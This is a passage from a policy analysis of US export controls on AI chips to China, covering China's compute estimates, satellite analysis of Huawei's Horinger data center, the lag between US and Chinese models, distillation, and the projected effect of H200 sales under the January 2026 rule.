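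The delay in sending data between China and distant data centers probably doesn't rule out large training runs on rented chips, although ChinaTalk suggests that it probably does. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but they don't need a fast connection to China, and a company can run the whole job inside one overseas cluster. A reader of the ChinaTalk article made much the same objection and thought that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. If so, rented chips are suitable for training on data that can leave the country and for serving customers outside China.

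### Two checks on the total

ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino that works backward from what Chinese models need. Corvino estimated the chips required for inference, assuming that they do useful work 55 percent of the time, and added a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents. This gave a minimum of around 558,000. To allow for chips in reserve, in transit or not yet running, ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20 percent of the whole fleet is in use:

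558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The result matches the count of chips almost exactly, although the two authors worked separately. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends on the assumed 20 percent, which came from conversations and common practice. At 40 percent the total would be 1.4 million, and at 10 percent it would be 5.6 million. The minimum of 558,000 is more solid because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

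A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the speech meant 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. The total would be only half as many H100s if it meant 8-bit operations.

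### How much was China expected to add in 2026?

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote CNAS's estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. One B300 has the processing power of about 2.5 H100s, so his central estimate equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald thought this was enough to train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at once. He also said that a single campus Oracle was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would have almost as much computing power.

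The forecast depended heavily on American policy. Grunewald expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60 percent of the new compute and Huawei's chips about 25 percent. The rest would be smuggled chips and other Huawei chips made illegally at foreign factories through intermediaries. Nvidia had delivered no H200s to the approved Chinese buyers by May 2026. Removing the H200s and changing nothing else lowers the central forecast from 800,000 H100-equivalents to 320,000. But Chinese companies that could not buy H200s might have smuggled or rented more chips. The forecast does not count rented chips.

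### Measuring a data center from above

Researchers can sometimes estimate a site's compute without its owner's help. Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI. Their method relies on the fact that computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the building must remove.

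Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images of the campus and recorded the type, size and number of the cooling units. They used these to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. They concluded that the North zone probably holds no powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. The four remaining buildings with dense cooling could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

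Next they looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that the blades were moving when the satellite passed. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, and the researchers expected the fourth to start by December. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the operating part at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion.

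Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each worth about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They compared the result with Huawei's sales and found that the campus would have taken about 11 percent of all 910Cs, which they thought plausible.

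SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Colossus 2 alone has roughly as much as all the legally imported and Huawei-made chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Two other sites in China probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would still be far below what Colossus 2 has now.

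The case study is good evidence about the size of China's largest data centers, but weaker evidence about the country's total computing power, which companies may have spread over many smaller sites. It also doesn't show the largest cluster that a Chinese company can use, which may be outside China. Grunewald expected the biggest joint cluster of Oracle and ByteDance in Southeast Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That equals about 625,000 H100s, nearly eight times as much as Horinger.

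### Why the US-China ratios differ

Pilz and Khan put the American advantage over China in AI computing power at 11 to 1 by the location of the data centers, but 8.1 to 1 by the nationality of the companies that use them. The ratios differ partly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts toward China's total by user but not by location.

The choice between measuring processing power and memory bandwidth matters even more. Among the top five developers on each side, the ratio is about 10 to 1 by processing power and 6.2 to 1 by memory bandwidth. Chips like the H20 can create such a difference. By processing power, the 1.5 million H20s in China equal about 224,000 H100s. But each H20 reads its memory about 1.2 times as fast as an H100, so by bandwidth they equal almost 1.8 million H100s. BIS limited processing power for years before it took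 account of bandwidth, and Chinese companies bought the chips that were still allowed.

An average of five developers also hides the differences between them. Pilz and Khan found that ByteDance has far more compute than DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's models are better known abroad. A ratio of 10 to 1 therefore overstates DeepSeek's compute and understates ByteDance's. Judging whether DeepSeek achieved more with less compute requires DeepSeek's own figure.

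The American lead is much smaller when measured by electrical capacity. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. These totals cover all kinds of data centers, including ones like the North zone at Horinger that probably have no advanced AI chips. Chinese AI chips also do less computation per watt. China's capacity indicates how many chips it could house and power if it could get them, and supports the view that electricity and buildings are not its main shortage.

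### Which comparison suits which question?

| Question | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute do the leading developers have for training and experiments? | Top five developers, processing power | about 10 to 1 |
| How many users and agents can the leading developers serve? | Top five developers, memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |
| How much compute can each country's companies use, wherever it is? | Nationality of user | 8.1 to 1 |
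| How much compute is on each country's own soil? | Location of data centers | 11 to 1 |
| How large a job can one data center handle? | Horinger and Colossus 2 | about 14 to 1 |

Comparing computing power by location is probably most useful for assessing the military purpose of the controls, because China's armed forces are unlikely to run secret work on chips that an American company owns and can switch off. It also shows roughly what Chinese companies would have left if Washington ended the rentals. Comparing by the user's nationality is better for assessing commercial competition, because customers don't care where the chips are.

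The shares based on ownership count only the compute that Chinese companies have bought openly or made. A defender of the controls might cite 5 percent as China's share of the world's AI compute, but this leaves out smuggling and rentals, the two main ways around the controls. The one-seventh share that a critic might cite includes about a million H100-equivalents that stay outside China and that American officials now have more power to restrict.

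All these figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. ChinaTalk counted 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, while the sales estimates that Cottier and Bye used had reached 907,000 by the end of March 2026. China's total can therefore grow by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents in a year while its share of the world's computing power falls.

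## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI so far?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but nobody has been able to measure by how much. Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, and several Chinese developers have blamed chip shortages for delays. The gap also depends on money, on how much Chinese companies learn from American models, and on the Nvidia chips they rented abroad or bought before the rules tightened.

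### How far behind are the models?

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, or roughly level with the best public American models of August 2025.

The seven-month average since 2023 from Epoch AI rests on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American. The index builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which models the share of a benchmark that a model gets right:

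**share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers find the values that best fit all the known results, which lets them compare models tested on different benchmarks. They can then look up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's level. The formula belongs to a family of methods called item response theory, which CAISI used to assess GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

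The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. The index puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But a small difference in scores can go with a long lag, because an easier benchmark can shrink the difference. Suppose a is 1 and the American model's C is one unit higher than the Chinese model's. On a benchmark whose difficulty equals the American model's capability, the two get 50 and 27 percent right. On a benchmark four units easier, the same models get 98 and 95 percent right, so the difference falls from 23 points to 3.

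*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes a problem with estimating the lag in months. Companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Matching it to the next American model above makes the lag look too short, while matching it to the one below makes the lag look too long. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results.

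The gap also varies by subject. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on the flagship model of the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, according to TechInformed. But on 41 tasks involving the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20.

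The British institute has also tracked how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well in three simulated networks as a model Anthropic had released in June.

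| Comparison | Date | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, CAISI | April 2026 | Suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
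| Best American and Chinese models, The Next Web | 2026 | Difference in scores | 2.7 percent |

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls, and its results have served a political purpose. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a press release from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's long-run average, which makes a large bias unlikely.

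Stronger Chinese models followed, which is a better reason to doubt that eight months was still the right figure by the summer. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that in June GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. Kimi K3 came out in July. The lags of about four months for open models are indirect evidence of a smaller gap. They don't compare countries, but several of the strongest open models are Chinese. All the CAISI and Epoch AI figures compare released models, so the true gap is wider if American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are.

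### Can Chinese companies serve as many users?

A company can be four months behind in quality and much further behind in the number of people it can serve. The second gap is harder to measure because companies don't report the requests they turn away or the products they never launch. DeepSeek gave a rare public sign of it in February 2025, when it stopped customers from adding credit to their accounts for several weeks because it was short of servers.

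The popularity of Chinese models is weak evidence of how many users Chinese data centers can handle, because American and European companies can run open Chinese models on their own chips. For example, Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, notes that Chinese models led token consumption in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Some of those requests may have been handled outside China.

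Tencent, the owner of WeChat, is less worried about inference than one would expect from the theory behind the controls. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, told analysts in November 2026 that Tencent's cloud business mainly runs inference and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, added that this was particularly true of the company's smaller, more efficient models. A company that serves small models may have enough chips for its current customers but too few to offer a frontier model to everyone.

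Alibaba's business is also growing fast despite the shortage. Its AI and cloud revenue rose 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. After the November rule, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that cloud growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent before recovering to 50 percent or more by 2028. If Wu is right, the controls will slow Alibaba's cloud growth for a year or two.

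### What do Chinese developers say about chips?

The best-known statement on the subject comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because they were half as efficient in model design and training and half as efficient in their use of data. Liang had little reason to exaggerate, since DeepSeek wasn't trying to raise money and hadn't yet released its most famous models. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek again blamed a lack of training compute, this time for the model's narrower knowledge of the world.

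Tencent made a similar complaint three months before the November 2026 rule. Tang Daosheng, who runs its cloud business, wrote in an internal magazine that a severe shortage of compute had slowed both model training and products, according to the Chinese business news report *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (每经网, 2026). Tang was answering critics who thought Tencent was slow at AI, so he had a motive to blame chips. He also admitted that the company had rebuilt its main model several times, which must have taken time too.

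The complaints became more specific after November 16, when BIS announced its limits on overseas rentals. Lau said that training the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Unnamed sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, would not arrive until mid-2027 (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026).

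Other developers are worried about supply within China. An analyst told Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, and that SMIC, the country's top contract chipmaker, is running at 98 percent of capacity. The analyst expected startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from their larger rivals.

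Alibaba was more confident. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect its Qwen models, and that chips from its own T-Head division could already train very large ones. But Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives it a reason to praise those chips. The Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion", according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press report by Chan Ho-him.

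The statements from before November are evidence that chips were already limiting Chinese developers. Most of the later statements are forecasts that the companies made within days of the rule, before they knew how strictly Washington would enforce it.

### Why is the cause hard to establish?

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how far behind Chinese models would be if Chinese companies could buy any chip. The years before the controls aren't a good baseline, because Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022.

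The controls also took effect unevenly. For a year after the October 2022 rule, Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which had the H100's processor but slower links between chips. They kept those chips after BIS closed that gap, and they also bought H20s. More recently they turned to renting chips. Parekh, relaying a report by The Information, writes that the vast majority of the Nvidia chips available to Moonshot were in data centers outside China, and that these chips were vital for training Kimi K3. The success of such a model therefore doesn't show how well Chinese engineers would do without Nvidia chips.

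The difference in private investment between the United States and China could also explain a lag of several months, even if there were no controls. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures that The Next Web reported. The controls may have caused part of this difference, though, because investors have less reason to fund a company that can't buy the chips it needs.

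The effect of the controls is hard to isolate even in November 2026, when Washington cut off a large source of compute within days, because other things changed at almost the same time. American companies had begun policing distillation much more aggressively in September, and Nvidia announced on November 17 that it was halting all sales to China. Z.ai, for example, had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

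### DeepSeek as a test case

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Many commentators said this proved the controls had failed, but that depends on which chips DeepSeek used and when it could legally buy them.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released a month earlier. V3's technical report says that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which works out to about 57 days. The report's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour and leaves out earlier research and experiments. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek added that it had used 512 H800s to train V3 into R1, and A100s for preparatory work.

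| Chip | DeepSeek's use | When sellers could ship it to China without a license |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Preparatory work | Until the fall of 2022 |
| H800 | Training V3 and R1 | From its launch until the fall of 2023 |

DeepSeek could have trained these models without smuggled chips if it bought its H800s before the 2023 revision took effect. But the chip counts come from DeepSeek itself, and a senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company also had access to large volumes of H100s, which have required an export license since 2022.

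On DeepSeek's account, R1 was a test of the 2022 rule, which had allowed exports of the H800. The chip's slower links were a manageable handicap. DeepSeek's engineers assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to moving data, and scheduled most transfers to happen while the other units were calculating. An H100 would have needed some of this effort too. Regulators had restricted link speed, which good programmers could work around, and a year later they restricted processing power instead.

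R1 also shows how few chips a good model could take in 2024. Training compute is roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a twelfth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The controls did not keep China far from the frontier in 2025. But DeepSeek later fell further behind, and its V4 Pro trailed the frontier by eight months in April 2026. It may have slipped because rivals were building far larger clusters, although we can't rule out ordinary setbacks from one company's record.

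### Did scarcity make Chinese models more efficient?

Chinese developers have continued to save compute since R1. Kimi K3 contains 896 "experts", or groups of parameters, and uses only 16 of them for each token. SemiAnalysis reports Moonshot's claim that the model's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports that Lau also said Tencent's computing efficiency is improving quickly every year.

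It's not clear that these savings, though impressive, are larger than everyone else's. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its 2.5-fold gain took about a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the industry's yearly gain at between 2 and 6 times. Unless Moonshot's measure leaves out large improvements, the company was improving at an ordinary pace, which doesn't make up for having fewer chips. Tencent's gains didn't make up for it either, since on the same call Lau forecast a longer wait for the next Hunyuan model.

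### How much of the progress comes from distillation?

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes it harder to judge the controls because it lets a company benefit from compute that someone else paid for. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. That is a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens in an ordinary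 training run. The researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on the companies they copy.

In September 2026, according to AsiaOne, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

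Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Prominent US companies also build products on Chinese models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026), but these are open models whose owners chose to publish them.

The most useful estimate of how much distillation helps comes from DeepSeek. According to Parekh's summary of The Information's report, its researchers said in internal discussions in October 2026 that they were about three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could widen to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. If so, distillation closes between a third and two-thirds of what would otherwise be a nine-month gap. This is a second-hand account of an informal guess, but the researchers had no obvious reason to play down their own work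 in private.

Distillation may also leave models weaker in areas where developers can't collect good examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest cyberattacks. A company that loses access to one model can distill another. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot has started distilling Google and Meta models since OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access.

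Some companies distill because they lack chips, and would probably distill less if they could buy as many as they wanted. Subtracting distillation from the record therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of chips.

### Three readings of the evidence

One reading is that the controls worked and the gap would be smaller without them. The statements by Liang, Tang and Lau support this, as does the simple lag model, in which less compute means a longer delay. But the effect of any one measure may be modest. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate that overseas data centers supply roughly 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute. With the illustrative values for g and h, losing all of that compute would add about two months to the lag. A company such as Moonshot, which rents most of its Nvidia chips, would lose much more.

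The ranking of companies within China fits this reading less well, because the companies that can afford the most compute do not always have the best models. Moonshot, a startup, produced Kimi K3, while Tencent, a much richer company, had to defend itself against criticism that it was slow. Talent and management evidently matter a great deal, at least among companies with enough chips to train a large model.

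Chinese AI is only a few months behind, which critics cite as evidence that the controls failed. The short gap counts strongly against promises of a lead of many years, but it is weak evidence that the controls caused no delay, because a gap of seven months could have been three without them. Chinese companies have also kept the gap short partly by using American chips and training on American models' answers (distillation), so their success doesn't show that they can do without either. Better evidence of failure would be a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, with little distillation, that matched the frontier within a few months.

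A third possibility is that the controls have had little time to take effect. A leading model was trained at the end of 2024 on chips that companies could legally buy in 2023, and companies could still rent chips until November 2026. If so, the gap should widen as the old chips fall further behind. By the summer of 2026 it had not clearly widened, and the lag of open models on cyberattacks had shrunk. Supporters can plausibly reply that rentals and distillation were making up for the chip shortage, but they could make the same argument indefinitely unless they name a date by which the gap should grow.

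The events of November make 2027 a reasonable test of the controls. If Moonshot keeps to its six-month schedule without its overseas chips, or Chinese models remain four to eight months behind while distillation is difficult, it will be hard to argue that chips are the main constraint. If Kimi K4 is delayed until mid-2027 and the measured gap approaches DeepSeek's figure of nine months, the controls will have had a visible effect, although researchers will still have to work out how much of the slowdown came from the crackdown on distillation.

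## How much would H200 sales add to Chinese computing power?

If a chip shortage is holding Chinese developers back, selling them H200s is the most direct way to relieve it. The rule that BIS issued in January 2026 would let China buy roughly 890,000 H200s. Together, they would have more than twice the computing power of the chips that analysts expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026, but only about half the computing power already in China.

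### The terms of the January 2026 rule

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a chip below the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth (21,000 and 6,500 gigabytes per second) qualifies for case-by-case review only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. That requirement stops Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and the H20. The seller then has to certify that it meets several conditions:

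- Its total exports of that chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. BIS measures both amounts in TPP, which for a single model is the same as counting chips.
- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States will test every shipment there before export. The laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip.
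- The exports will not delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The buyer is not a military or blacklisted organization, and no such organization will get remote access to the chips. The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any customers in China and seven other places who will rent the chips.
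- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees.

The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for shipments from third countries and for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China to qualify for the easier review.

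This detour lets the government collect its 25 percent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip that arrives for testing is an import. President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) put a 25 percent duty on such chips from January 15. It exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses. It also rules out the refund that importers can often claim on goods they re-export.

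The duty applies only to chips within narrow technical bands. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, one band covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. That includes the H200 but not the H100, whose memory is slower. A second band includes AMD's MI325X.

The charge would raise little money, whatever it means as a bargaining precedent. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the maximum at about $6.75 billion, or 0.13 percent of federal tax revenue. The $6.75 billion is a quarter of the price of a million chips at $27,000 each, which is what Chinese buyers were reportedly offered.

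### How many chips does the cap allow?

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders, gives the most detailed estimate. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and assume that 2 million of these were H200s. They then add AMD's MI325X chips, which are equivalent to another 97,000 H200s. If American users received 85 percent of this total, half of their share would be about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

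The Institute for Progress used the same sales data in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), but assumed that 75 percent of the chips stayed in the United States. That gives 817,000 chips, and the institute allows for up to a million in case it undercounted sales. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* gets about a million by assuming that Americans bought all 2 million H200s. The estimates are similar partly because they use much the same sales figures, and neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes sales in enough detail to check them.

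The cap rises with American purchases, but probably not by much. IAPS expected it to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, which would require American customers to buy 300,000 more each quarter. The Institute for Progress reports that sales of H100s and H200s outside China fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. At that rate the cap would grow by fewer than 12,000 chips a quarter.

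Sales of other chips could add much more computing power. H100s and several AMD chips also meet the technical limits, and CNAS calculates that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the administration approved them all. Egan and Sanders expected the administration to approve only the two chips subject to the duty.

### An increase of 250 percent, but over what?

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* forecasts that 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. An increase of 250 percent means that the new chips equal 2.5 times the baseline:

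890,000 / 2.5 = 356,000 H200-equivalents

An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so this baseline is a fifth of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China. It is close to estimates of what Chinese factories would make in a single year. The 250 percent therefore describes how much faster China could add compute in 2026. Reading it as growth in China's total computing power would overstate the effect about fivefold.

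McGuire writes that a million H200s would increase the compute installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone.

| Forecast | Chips sold | Effect | Chinese baseline in H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 890,000 | Increase of over 250 percent | At most 356,000 |
| CNAS | 890,000 | Over twice Chinese output | 390,000 |
| McGuire | 1 million | Increase of 250 percent | 400,000 |
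| Institute for Progress | Up to 1 million | About four times Chinese output | About 250,000 |
| CFR | 3 million | At least triple China's additions | At most 1.5 million |

CNAS's baseline is an average of two very different forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer chip about as fast as an H100. If each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H200 and each newer chip as one, the forecasts are equivalent to 228,000 and 556,000 H200s. The 890,000 imported chips would equal 3.9 times Chinese output under the first forecast and 1.6 times under the second.

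These conversions use the speeds on the chips' data sheets. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100. With that figure, CNAS's baseline falls to about 320,000, and the increase from H200 sales rises from about 230 percent to 280 percent.

McGuire chose the three-million-chip scenario in December 2025, before the rule existed, because it would give China a similar share of Nvidia's business to the one it had before the controls. To avoid exaggerating the effect of the imports, he used a high forecast of two million Huawei chips in 2026. He still concluded that China would gain more compute in one year than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. But three million is more than three times what the cap allows, so the scenario shows what unrestricted sales might do.

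### What if only part of the cap is delivered?

The next table compares partial deliveries with IAPS's implied baseline and with two ChinaTalk totals, one for compute inside China and one for all compute Chinese companies use.

| Share of cap delivered | H200-equivalents | Increase over one year's additions (356,000) | Increase over compute inside China (1.8 million) | Increase over all compute used (2.8 million) |
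|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 89,000 | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| 50 percent | 445,000 | 125% | 25% | 16% |
| 100 percent | 890,000 | 250% | 49% | 32% |

Grunewald's forecast for 2026 implied about 480,000 H200s, close to the middle row. The first reported deliveries were far below even the top row, at about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

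The simple lag model gives a rough estimate of how much these amounts would shorten China's lag. With g = h = 3, a 32 percent increase in all the compute China uses would shorten it by about 1.5 months. Sales at half the cap would shorten it by less than a month, and sales at a tenth of the cap by about five days. Three million chips would shorten it by four months. But the model treats China as a single developer, and a company that doubled its own compute would gain almost four months.

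The effect would also fade unless the sales continued. CNAS notes that the American lead would still widen if US compute kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed. Egan and Sanders think this would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

### Why inference gains more

The H200 reads its memory 43 percent faster than the H100, so 890,000 H200s have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.27 million H100s. Memory bandwidth usually limits inference, so IAPS expects the chips to boost inference even more than training.

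The sales would also bring China high-bandwidth memory, the component its chipmakers lack most. Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM3e, a recent kind of this memory, so sales up to the full cap would bring China more than five million stacks. McGuire points out that US rules ban the export of this memory to China when it is sold separately. He also found that the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China that Trump had declined to approve.

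H200 sales would add more to inference capacity than to processing power when compared with new Chinese chips, but probably not when compared with China's whole stock, which already includes 1.5 million H20s with fast memory. If the other chips in China have roughly the H100's balance of memory and processing power, the whole stock equals about 3.4 million H100s by bandwidth. Selling the full cap of H200s would then add 38 percent to China's inference capacity and 49 percent to its processing power. China had already bought much of the inference capacity it was allowed, so for the country as a whole the H200 would do more to relieve the shortage of processing power for training.

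### What would the chips mean for one company?

IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek about as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 had in March 2026. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. That is 8,000 monthly users per chip, or about five minutes of chip time per user each month. This may be enough for people who ask a chatbot an occasional question, since a chip can answer many of them at once, but agents that work for hours would need much more.

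The Commerce Department allowed each of the first ten or so approved firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. That is far below 280,000 for any single buyer. If all ten had used their full allowance, they would have bought 750,000 chips, most of the cap.

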